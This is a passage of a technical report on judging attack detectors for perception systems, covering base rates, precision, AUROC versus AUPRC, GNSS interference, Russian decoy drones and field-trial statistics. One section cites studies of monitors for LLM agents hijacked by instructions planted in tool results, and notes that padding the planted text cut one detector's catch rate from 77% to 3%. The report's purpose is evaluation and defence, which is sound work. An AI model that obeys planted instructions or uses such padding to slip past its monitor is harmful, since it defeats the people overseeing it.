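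In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied cars that exchange lidar data so that each can see around obstacles. An attacker who controls one of the cars can send data that adds or hides an object. In their defence, each car shares a map of which areas are free, occupied or unknown, and the others look for contradictions. The defence detected 91.5% of attacks in simulated traffic, with a false-positive rate of 3%. At those rates, 24% of the alarms would be true if 1 in 100 inputs were manipulated, but only 3% would be if 1 in 1,000 were.

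*Detect and Suppress* (2026) measures what happens after the alarm, using robots whose software turns camera images and instructions into movements. In one test, patches reduced the share of tasks the robot completed to 30%. A defence that intervened only when its detector raised an alarm increased this to 46%. Without the detector, the defence intervened all the time and the robot completed no tasks. False alarms can therefore do more damage than the attack if the response interferes with normal work.

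*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks, using 94,000 images. It found that how well the system still detected the attacked object was a better guide to a defence's performance than how accurately the defence detected patches.

### How the class ratio inflates scores

Laboratory scores can overstate performance in the field because the test contains too many attacks, the benign data are too easy, or the attacks do not adapt to the detector. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured all three effects in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. The study covers agents rather than perception systems. These agents are language models that use tools such as email or payment services, and an attacker can hijack them by planting instructions in the data the tools return. The detectors examine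 a record of each session afterwards. The same base-rate arithmetic applies to images, but the error rates don't carry over to military sensors.

Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacked or anomalous samples made up between 16% and 86% of each test set that also included normal samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested several detectors themselves. One with an AUROC of 0.879 caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. With equal numbers of hijacked and normal sessions, 80% of its alarms would be true. When 2% of sessions are hijacked, that share drops to 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one.

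Their results also show how little AUROC reveals about precision. AlignmentCheck is a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it with two different language models on the same recorded sessions:

| Language model used by AlignmentCheck | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
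| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

The AUROCs are almost equal, but the second version's alarms are more than three times as likely to be true.

The class ratio can also change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces. Both had an accuracy of 94.7%, but the ensemble caught 96% of the synthetic faces and the single detector caught 90%. A buyer might well have chosen the ensemble on these results, but at a base rate of 1% the single detector's alarms are far more likely to be true, as the earlier comparison of the two showed. AUROC favoured the single detector, by 0.996 to 0.990, but that gap hardly suggests such a large difference in precision. This study is also an analogy, because although it used images,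 nobody had made the faces to deceive a perception system.

Medical researchers have the same problem with software that looks for early tumours in the oesophagus. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that even balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases correctly cleared, may overstate a tool's usefulness. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when half the inputs in a test set are manipulated.

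### Counting false alarms by frame

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) studies perception, but its detectors look for unusual events in surveillance video, such as a bicycle on a footpath, rather than attacks. Rashidi combined four image-recognition networks with four video datasets and tested each detector on its own dataset and on the other three. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour.

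An hour of video at 10 frames a second has only 36,000 frames, so that median means the detectors flagged nearly nine in ten normal frames. Random guessing that caught 90% of unusual frames would produce 32,400 false alarms an hour. Three quarters of Rashidi's tests used a dataset the detector had not learned from, and their average AUROC was 0.499, no better than chance. The median therefore mostly reflects detectors that did not work in a new place. Detectors tested on the dataset they had learned from still produced a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour.

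A guard would receive fewer than 32,000 alerts if the system merged consecutive flagged frames. Rashidi is right that such a detector would be useless, but the figure can't be compared with a count of alarms per track or per flight.

### Benign data that are too easy

Precision also depends on which benign inputs the tester includes. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 in Abbasi and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which were harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. With the base rate fixed at 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% figure comes from a mixture in which 27% of the benign sessions were hard negatives. Changing the benign sessions from all ordinary to all hard negatives therefore cut precision to a third, about as much as making attacks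 three times rarer would.

AutoDetect's benign test images were the same photographs without the patch. The team did not set out to include markings that look like patches, though some photographs may have contained them. Of the three patches they tried, a checkerboard was the easiest to detect, which they attribute to its strong contrast, rarely seen in the real world. By the same reasoning, an unpatched vehicle with bold tactical markings or a large printed sign might score highly. In the shared-lidar system, a benign car's perception error can be a hard negative, because the defence looks for contradictions between maps and such an error can produce one without an attack.

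If benign and manipulated data come from different sources, a detector may learn to recognise the source instead of the manipulation. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the real faces all had one set of JPEG compression settings and the synthetic faces all had another, so software could have separated them without examining the pixels. The researchers also tested the detectors on 80 screenshots, and none was clearly better than chance. They can't tell whether this was due to the new subject matter or the loss of the compression clue.

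One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which read the full text of each session, reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. On sessions from a different benchmark, its AUROC was 0.52. The software that generated the first set of sessions used different templates for normal and attacked ones. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of normal training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. A perfect false-positive rate can therefore be a sign that a detector has learned quirks of the dataset instead of signs of an attack.

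*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Daniel Arp and colleagues, demonstrates the effect with malicious Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, one detector caught 96% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 85%. In the first test, the address of Google's store was one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one.

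More varied test data can expose some of these shortcuts. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trained detectors on clean images and images with one kind of patch, then tested them on patches they had not seen and added natural noise to both clean and patched images. An equivalent test for drones would use compressed, blurred and badly lit video of vehicles with odd but harmless markings. It would still not reveal the base rate, but its false-positive rate would be more believable.

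### Attacks that do not adapt

Most of the tests above used attacks designed to fool the perception system, not the attack detector. An attacker who learns how the detector works can try to fool both. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* advises researchers to assume that this will happen in most cases. In the same paper, Arp and his colleagues reviewed 30 leading security papers and found that more than half described the attacker inadequately.

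Byrd Victorica and colleagues did test SpaNN this way. They trained new patches to fool the object detector and SpaNN together, varying the weight on escaping SpaNN. As they increased the weight, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches' ability to fool the object detector fell faster, which gives SpaNN some protection. The same patches also escaped other patch detectors that they were not designed to escape. Two of those, Jedi and Themis, lost much more of their detection rate than their developers had reported for adaptive attacks. The 2025 comparison of 11 patch defences likewise found that adaptive attacks could get past existing defences to a substantial degree.

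An attacker might be able to evade AutoDetect without any training, by using a smaller patch. On general photographs, AutoDetect's AUROC was 0.965 for patches 25 pixels wide, the same width as the squares it examines, but 0.53 for 15-pixel patches and 0.50 for 10-pixel patches. In attack tests on military images, Liezenga and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training data of the newer of two object detectors, and the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39%. They nevertheless doubt that such small patches do enough harm to matter. Having AutoDetect examine 10-pixel squares instead raised its AUROC for 10-pixel patches only to 0.63 and lowered it for 25-pixel patches to 0.80.

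Changing the attack doesn't affect the false-positive rate, since the benign inputs stay the same. When attacks are rare, precision therefore falls almost in proportion to the detection rate. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attackers' planted text, their detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. Its false-positive rate remained 19%, so an input that triggered an alarm would now be less likely to be an attack than one that didn't. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack the agent.

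### Precision, recall and the area under their curve

For rare attacks, Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall (the detection rate). In their example, benign inputs outnumber attacks 100 to 1. The detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but at a threshold that catches 99% of attacks, about half of its alarms are false. The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, shows this problem.

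They caution that precision is misleading if the test data contain a higher proportion of attacks than the field does, as a balanced test set would. In that case they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives. However, this coefficient also changes with the class ratio, so a realistic base rate still needs to be stated. They still consider ROC curves useful for comparing detectors, but advise looking only at the part with tolerable false-positive rates.

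A more contested claim is that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally a better summary than AUROC when one class is rare. Two 2026 papers still favour AUPRC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* calls the precision-recall curve "often more informative" for such data, and *VAE-Inf* makes the same case, citing a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the general claim is wrong. They show that both measures can be written as averages over thresholds, with one threshold placed at the score of each manipulated input:

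AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR / share of all inputs that raise an alarm]

The extra denominator is small at high thresholds, where few inputs raise an alarm, so AUPRC gives more weight to false positives there. Suppose a benign input ranks first and an attack ranks second. Swapping the two raises the precision at that attack from 50% to 100%. Swapping a similar pair a thousand places down hardly changes precision, but both swaps improve AUROC by the same amount.

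McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the attacks are. If a fleet's operators can check only the highest-scoring alarms, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most and AUPRC is a sensible choice. If missing an attack is much worse than checking a false alarm, the metric should give more weight to attacks with low scores, which AUPRC weights least.

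AUPRC can also favour groups in which attacks are common. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues took two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the changes that most improved the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved in the 5% group but got worse in the 1% group. When they used AUROC instead, it improved in both. A developer who tuned a drone fleet's detector for AUPRC might therefore make it better on a heavily attacked part of the front but worse on a quiet one, where a surprise attack could do more harm.

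This objection is compatible with most of Arp and colleagues' advice, since an operator still needs to know the precision at a stated threshold and base rate. McDermott and colleagues object to the idea that AUPRC is always the better way to compare detectors when attacks are rare. An AUPRC from a balanced test is also hard to interpret, because random scores give about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 when one input in 1,000 is manipulated. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating AUPRC for several base rates. For their detector with an AUROC of 0.879, AUPRC is 0.52 at a base rate of 10% and 0.16 at 1%.

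*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for tasks that need a limit on the share of alarms that are false. AUROC places no limit on that share, and maximizing AUPRC means seeking the lowest share at each detection rate. The paper instead sets the limit and looks for the highest detection rate within it. This suits a fleet with only a few people to check alarms. But to apply the limit in the field, the developer has to know roughly how often attacks occur there, which a laboratory test can't show.

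## How often perception systems are attacked

Measuring the base rate requires counting attacks where the system operates. Armies have published very few counts of attacks on their cameras and radars. Airlines have much better records of interference with satellite navigation because their aircraft automatically log the loss of a GPS signal.

### Interference with satellite navigation

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. According to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, though the last figure is provisional. From August 2021 to the end of 2025, the data include about 1.5 million losses across 30.7 million flights. One flight can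 lose the signal several times, so the share of flights affected in 2025 was at most 5.7%.

Jamming drowns out the satellites with noise, so the receiver stops giving a position and the crew usually notices at once. With spoofing, the receiver keeps working but gives a wrong position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. Solar storms, reflections from buildings and faulty equipment can also interrupt the signal. IATA's count of lost signals therefore includes losses that no adversary caused, and it misses spoofing whenever the receiver keeps reporting a position. This means 57.1 per 1,000 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of spoofing. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing for the programme.

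Some of the increase since 2021 may also be natural, since solar activity rose over the same period and peaked around 2024.

Jamming is a borderline case of a manipulated input because, unlike spoofing, it leaves the system with no position instead of a false one, which is obvious without an attack detector. It can still cause errors later, for instance if a jammed drone estimates its position from speed and heading and puts a truck in the wrong place on the map. IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. They presumably aim much of it at drones and missiles, not airliners, but a false position is a manipulated input regardless of the intended target. IATA also lists a malfunctioning television transmitter as a cause of interference, which produces benign inputs that may look just like jamming.

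Crews report far fewer events than their aircraft record. From January 2023 to September 2024, crews filed 0.77 interference reports per 1,000 flights, while aircraft recorded an average of about 47 losses per 1,000, or roughly 60 for every report. The number of unreported attacks is unknown, because some unreported losses were not caused by attacks and some spoofing appears in neither figure. Reports probably miss spoofing more often than jamming, because spoofing is harder for crews to notice.

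The false-positive rate an engineer can accept depends heavily on which of these two figures is right. Suppose a detector finds 95% of attacks, and at least half of its alarms must be true. Its false-positive rate can be at most 0.07% if the crew reports give the right base rate, but up to 4.7% if the recorded losses do.

Reports are also a doubtful guide to trends. In its safety report for 2025, IATA found that reported jamming had risen 67% since 2023 and reported spoofing 193%. Recorded losses per flight rose 43% over the same two years. The first two figures are based on counts of reports, so more flights and greater awareness among crews could explain part of the growth. But spoofing reports nearly tripled, and awareness seems unlikely to explain all of that.

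The rate varies widely by region. Europe's aviation safety agency lists the areas around the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and Middle East, the Baltic near Kaliningrad, and the Arctic parts of Finland and Norway. IATA's data also include places such as Iceland, Delhi, Yangon, Brasília and Cape Town, and its maps show new hotspots over the past three years. Some of these places are far from any war, which is another reason not to treat every loss as an attack.

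The worldwide average of 57.1 losses per 1,000 flights may be far from a particular airline's rate. If, hypothetically, a tenth of flights crossed hotspots and suffered nine tenths of the losses, there would be 514 losses per 1,000 flights through the hotspots and 6 per 1,000 elsewhere. The average would be wrong by a factor of nine for both groups.

The duration of each event is a further complication. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. By then, an aircraft may have left the affected area and be receiving genuine signals, but its position is still missing or wrong. Someone labelling the data minute by minute would have to decide whether to count those minutes as attacked.

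Airliners are also a poor stand-in for military drones, which fly where armies most want to disrupt navigation. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 16-element antennas, which help a drone resist electronic interference, among the reasons Russian attack drones were getting through more often. Russia probably wouldn't pay for such antennas if interference were rare over Ukraine, but their use doesn't show how often it occurs.

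### Striped vehicles

The evidence about cameras is much thinner. *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report by Chapple for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes Russian military vehicles with vivid stripes like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. Experts told Chapple that the stripes were meant to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. One of them, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, explained that a striped vehicle no longer resembles the images the classifier was trained on. He thought the paint might work better than many people realise, but that any one pattern would work only briefly. Presumably the Ukrainians could retrain the software on pictures of the striped trucks.

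Many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions, according to *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list (Novak, 2026).

These reports don't establish how many vehicles the Russians painted, or whether any classifier failed to recognise one. Pictures on social media can't show how many were painted, because people share photographs of odd trucks and not of plain ones. The base rate also depends on the total number of vehicles. If 50 trucks out of 500 were striped, the base rate would be 10%, and about nine in ten of the hypothetical fleet's alarms would be true. If the total were 50,000, the base rate would be 0.1%, and only about one in ten alarms would be true.

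Whether the classifiers failed affects the harm, but not necessarily the base rate. Under the definition used here, a truck the Russians striped to deceive a classifier is a manipulated input even if the classifier recognises it. Some laboratory studies count only successful attacks, as Wan and Yang did when they tested their detector. A detection rate measured that way should be used with the base rate of successful attacks, which would be lower than the share of striped trucks.

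### Decoys in Russian drone attacks

Ukraine has published far more about decoys. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its raids with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds under the name Geran. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the two main types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens the radar echo so that defenders treat a cheap decoy as an armed drone.

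The Ukrainian Air Force's figures come mostly from its spokesman, Yurii Ihnat. In February 2025 he described most attacks as "50-50" between armed drones and decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). After a record raid that July, he said a little over 300 of the drones were armed (*There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs*, 2025). *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025) puts the total that night at 728. In a later interview Ihnat estimated that 60% of the drones are armed and 40% are decoys (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

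Since 8 September 2025, Ukrainian officials have also published an approximate number of armed drones. Anokhin, who writes for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, compiled these numbers by month. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, and the Institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) give figures for 2026.

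| Period | Drones launched | Armed | Share not armed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most attacks, early 2025 | not given | 50% | 50% | Romanenko |
| Night of 9 July 2025 | 728 | about 300 | 59% | Interfax-Ukraine, Ihnat |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 3,063 | 42% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 40% | Anokhin |
| Night of 5–6 December 2025 | 653 | 300 | 54% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 63% | 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
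| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |

The share of decoys seems to have fallen, but the early figures are rough. Anokhin's table also gives figures for armed drones from January to August 2025, before the official numbers began. The armed share is 59% in each of those months, so he evidently applied a fixed ratio. The Air Force's statements at the time imply a lower share, about 50% in February and 41% on the night of 9 July.

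Decoys work because they resemble real attack drones, which also makes them hard to count. An expert in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* said it is hard to tell a decoy from a Shahed until someone shoots it down, especially at night. The official share of decoys therefore depends partly on wreckage and partly on judgment.

By October 2026, published totals for Russian drones also differed. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) counts 6,473 Shahed-type drones and gives no number for decoys. According to *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026), Ihnat announced more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers for the same month, which is at least 8,740 in all.

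If the first count leaves out decoys and the second includes them, the gap of about 2,270 suggests a decoy share of 26%. As a partial check, the armed forces' interception rates (66% for jets and 89% for conventional Shaheds) and the total shot down imply about 3,900 jets. That is close to Ihnat's number, so the gap is mostly among propeller drones, the group that includes the known decoys. But Owl Insight, an anonymous tracker, judged in its tally of night raids, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), that Russia used few pure decoys in November. The current share could be a quarter or much less.

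### When a decoy counts as a manipulated input

A decoy counts as an attack if its builder meant the perception system to err and the system is supposed to tell the decoy from what it imitates. A radar that has to separate armed drones from harmless ones makes an error when it labels a Gerbera decoy a Shahed, but a radar that only has to find and follow flying objects makes no error when it follows the Gerbera. The same raid can therefore have a base rate of 40% for one system and zero for another.

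Decoys and weapons are also becoming less distinct. Anokhin notes that some decoys carry small shaped charges and that some film the ground. Rushton describes a new version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. A radar that classifies a Gerbera-2 as a threat is correct, so counting every Gerbera as a decoy would overstate the base rate of attacks on perception systems.

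The published shares also cover only the drones that Russia launched, while radars track birds, aircraft and Ukraine's own drones as well. Russia launched about 2,070 unarmed decoys in December 2025. If Ukrainian radars had tracked 100,000 objects that month (an invented number), decoys would have made up about 2% of the tracks rather than 40%. The 40% figure applies only after an earlier stage has picked out the Russian long-range drones.

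It is also unclear how well decoys deceive software, as opposed to the people who choose targets. Maurin, whose company makes decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a familiar decoy.

### Why one average misleads

Anokhin found that up to 80% of the drones in small raids were armed, while the armed share usually fell in mass attacks. Large raids often accompany missiles, partly to exhaust the air defences so that more missiles get through, and decoys do this well. But the unarmed share can differ between raids of similar size. Russia sent 653 drones on the night of 5–6 December and 635 on the night of 22–23 December, and 54% were unarmed on the first night and 37% on the second.

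These differences would change how often an alarm is false. Suppose a detector labels 90% of decoys correctly and mislabels 10% of armed drones as decoys. The armed drones are the benign inputs here, since nobody has disguised them. At the December average of 40% decoys, 14% of the drones labelled as decoys would be armed. On the night of 5–6 December it would have been 9%, and in a small raid with 20% decoys it would be 31%. A commander who relied on the monthly average when letting labelled drones pass would take more than twice the expected risk in the small raid.

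The base rate can also depend on the type of target. If the gap in the October 2026 figures consists of decoys and all of them have propellers, decoys would make up 48% of propeller drones and none of the jets. The average of 26% would be wrong for both types. A radar can often tell propeller drones from jets because the jets reach 600 kilometres an hour.

Russia can change its mix of drones within weeks, so a decoy share measured in spring 2026 would have been a poor guide to the autumn. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a Ukrainian industry estimate that jets made up about 15% of the drones in June 2026. By August they made up two thirds of some strikes. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine failed to stop 255 jets and about 70 other drones in the last full week of November.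 It gives interception rates of 77% for jets and 91% for the others, which implies that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jets and 800 other drones that week.

Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, see these changes as a response to Ukraine's defences. Ukraine built large numbers of interceptor drones in the first half of the year, and Russia turned to jets, which were harder for the interceptors to catch. Prices may have mattered too. Maurin puts a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars or more, but a Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $2,500. A decoy may therefore not be worth its price to Russia if Ukraine shoots it down with a drone instead of a missile.

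A useful base rate is therefore conditional on what the operators already know, such as the region, the size of the raid and the speed of the target. This is also the argument for changing a detector's threshold with the threat level. Rates are harder to estimate for narrower categories, because each contains fewer past attacks, and there may be none for a new tactic such as the striped trucks.

### Why the alarms do not reveal the base rate

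An engineer might hope to avoid all this counting by running the attack detector for a week and working backwards from the number of alarms. The share of inputs that raise an alarm is:

alarm rate = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

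The drone fleet produced 100,000 tracks in a week, ten of them manipulated. Its detector had a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it would raise about 1,009 alarms on average, an alarm rate of 1.0094%. The formula gives (0.010094 − 0.01)/0.94, or 0.0001, which is the true proportion of manipulated tracks.

Now suppose that the engineer still believes the false-positive rate is 1%, but in the field it is slightly different.

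| Actual false-positive rate | Alarms in the week | Estimated number of manipulated tracks | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 909 | −96 | 10 |
| 1.0% | 1,009 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1% | 1,109 | 116 | 10 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate makes the estimated attack rate either nearly twelve times too high or negative. Slightly more video compression could easily cause a change of that size. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the false-positive rate was more than three times as high on hard negatives as in ordinary sessions.

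To estimate the base rate to within half its value, the engineer would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.005 percentage points. Even if errors on different tracks were independent, measuring it that precisely with 95% confidence would take about 17 million benign tracks, more than three years of the fleet's output. The engineer would also have to be sure that those tracks were benign, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. Even a perfectly known false-positive rate would not be enough to estimate the base rate from a single week of data, because chance alone would typically move the number of false alarms by about 32 in either direction, three times the number of attacks.

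The estimator works much better when attacks are common. If 40% of the tracks were manipulated and the false-positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 40.1%. The main source of error is then the detection rate. If the enemy found a pattern that cut the detection rate from 95% to 50%, the estimate would be 21%. A skilful attacker therefore makes attacks look rarer than they are. If the detection rate fell below the false-positive rate, as it did when Abbasi and colleagues padded their attacks, additional attacks would lower the alarm rate.

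GPS losses raise the same difficulty. We can treat each loss in 2025 as an alarm on a separate flight and assume that jamming always causes a loss. The formula then gives a jamming rate of 3.8% if 2% of flights would have lost the signal without jamming, but 0.7% if 5% would have, and the count of losses is equally consistent with both.

Checking each alarm removes the need to know the false-positive rate. If the fleet's officers examined all 1,009 alarms and confirmed nine or ten attacks, they could divide that number by the detection rate and estimate about ten manipulated tracks. The estimate would still be uncertain, because if the detector caught 9.5 attacks a week on average, it could easily catch five or fifteen in a single week. The officers would also have to recognise the attacks, and the detection rate would have to hold for the methods the enemy actually used, including patterns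 that no laboratory had tested.

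## Measuring false alarms in field trials

The drone fleet's 1% false-positive rate has so far been an assumption. To measure it, engineers have to run the detector on benign tracks in the field and count how many it flags.

### How to run the trial

1. Fix the counting unit and decide when several alarms count as one. For the fleet, the unit is a vehicle track, and repeated alarms on one track count once.
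2. Record ordinary operation in the places and seasons where the fleet will fly. The recordings should include whole flights, with the fog, glare and bad connections that an engineer might be tempted to cut out.
3. Freeze the software and the threshold before the trial starts, using separate data.
4. Run the detector silently. The system logs every score and alarm but doesn't show them to operators, who might otherwise fly differently to get a better look at a suspect truck.
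5. Have people check every alarm against evidence that the detector did not use. Mixing in some tracks without alarms stops the checkers from assuming that every clip they see is suspicious.
6. Report the false alarms, benign tracks and flight hours for each condition, such as fog, snow, forest or camera model, as well as in total.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose a trial produces ten false alarms on 100,000 benign tracks, a rate of 0.01%. If eight of them came from 5,000 tracks filmed in fog, the rate is 0.16% in fog and about 0.002% otherwise. The overall rate would greatly underestimate the false alarms to expect during a foggy week.

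### Setting the threshold beforehand

Engineers usually choose a threshold by running the detector on benign data and allowing a fixed share of inputs to score above it. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem et al., 2026) analyses this rule for a detector of traffic floods on industrial networks. The same statistics apply to cameras, although that detector's error rates do not. With 20,000 independent benign inputs and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the rule lets 200 inputs exceed the threshold. The true rate will then be above 1% about half the time, because the threshold depends partly on which inputs happened to be sampled. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, the engineer should let only 176 inputs exceed the threshold.

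An engineer with very little data can't be confident that a threshold will meet its false-alarm target. If the threshold is set above all *n* benign scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds a target β is (1 − β)^*n*. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, where they tested monitors that warn when a robot arm is about to fail at a task. They wanted false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs, but had only five runs for calibration in their tests on recordings of real robots. Even a threshold above all five scores would have a 59% chance of missing that target, and 95% confidence of meeting it would take 29 successful runs. They set a 50% target for the real recordings and reported no false-alarm rate for them. At the same confidence level, the fleet's target of 1 in 10,500 would take about 31,500 independent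 benign tracks.

More data won't help if they differ from the data the detector later receives. In *RESCUE* (2026), another study of robot monitors, one monitor had a threshold set for 5% false alarms on validation data but averaged 26.5% in testing.

A threshold can also come from a mathematical model of the sensor's errors, which needs no calibration data but fails if the model is wrong. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulated a swarm of 16 drones that checks whether its navigation signals come from satellites. A transmitter a few kilometres away lies in a slightly different direction from each drone, which leaves a small pattern in the signals' arrival times across the swarm. Park and Yoo set the threshold to give a false alarm in one of every 512 ten-second windows. The threshold worked as long as each measurement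 error was independent of the last, but when errors persisted for two seconds or more, between 88% and 100% of the benign windows raised an alarm.

A corrected version of the test brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.05% and 0.35%, provided it used the correct value for how long errors typically persisted. When it used twice that value, the rate was 27% to 61% in the cases where errors lasted ten seconds or more. Park and Yoo note that nobody has yet measured this duration for the small receivers that drones carry. The false-alarm rate they designed for is therefore still a prediction.

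### How many benign inputs a trial needs

If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent benign inputs raise no false alarm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a trial needs about 300,000 benign inputs with no false alarms. The factor of 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

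Many laboratory tests are far too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. One test of the patch detector SpaNN may have used only 66 clean images. Even with no false alarms on those images, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 4.4%. Abbasi and colleagues' text-reading detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, which gives an upper limit of 0.36%, but only for sessions like those in the sample.

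If the trial produces *x* false alarms, the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of *p* that solves:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.05, summed over *k* from 0 to *x*

The left side is the chance of seeing *x* or fewer false alarms. A spreadsheet can find the answer as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. When false alarms are rare, the limit is close to a fixed number divided by *n*:

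| False alarms in the trial | 95% upper limit | Inputs needed to show 1 in 10,500 | Inputs needed to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 31,500 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 49,800 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 66,100 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 110,400 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 178,100 | 1,696,000 |

Wan and Yang's 27 false alarms on 100,000 photographs, for example, give an upper limit of 0.037%, compared with the measured 0.027%.

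The shortest trial is the hardest for a good detector to pass. A detector that truly averages one false alarm in 21,000 tracks has half the false-alarm rate the fleet requires, but it would pass a trial of 31,500 tracks with no false alarms allowed only 22% of the time. It would pass a trial of 178,100 tracks with up to ten allowed about three times in four. A detector that only just met the requirement would pass either trial 5% of the time, so the longer trial accepts more good detectors without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

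The fleet produces 100,000 tracks a week, so even the longer trial would take less than two weeks if every track were independent.

### Frames from the same flight

Frames and tracks from one flight share the same weather, camera and landscape, so they give less information than the same number of inputs from separate flights. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for this. If each flight contributes *m* frames and the correlation between the outcomes of any two frames in a flight is ρ, the effective number of independent frames is:

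*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

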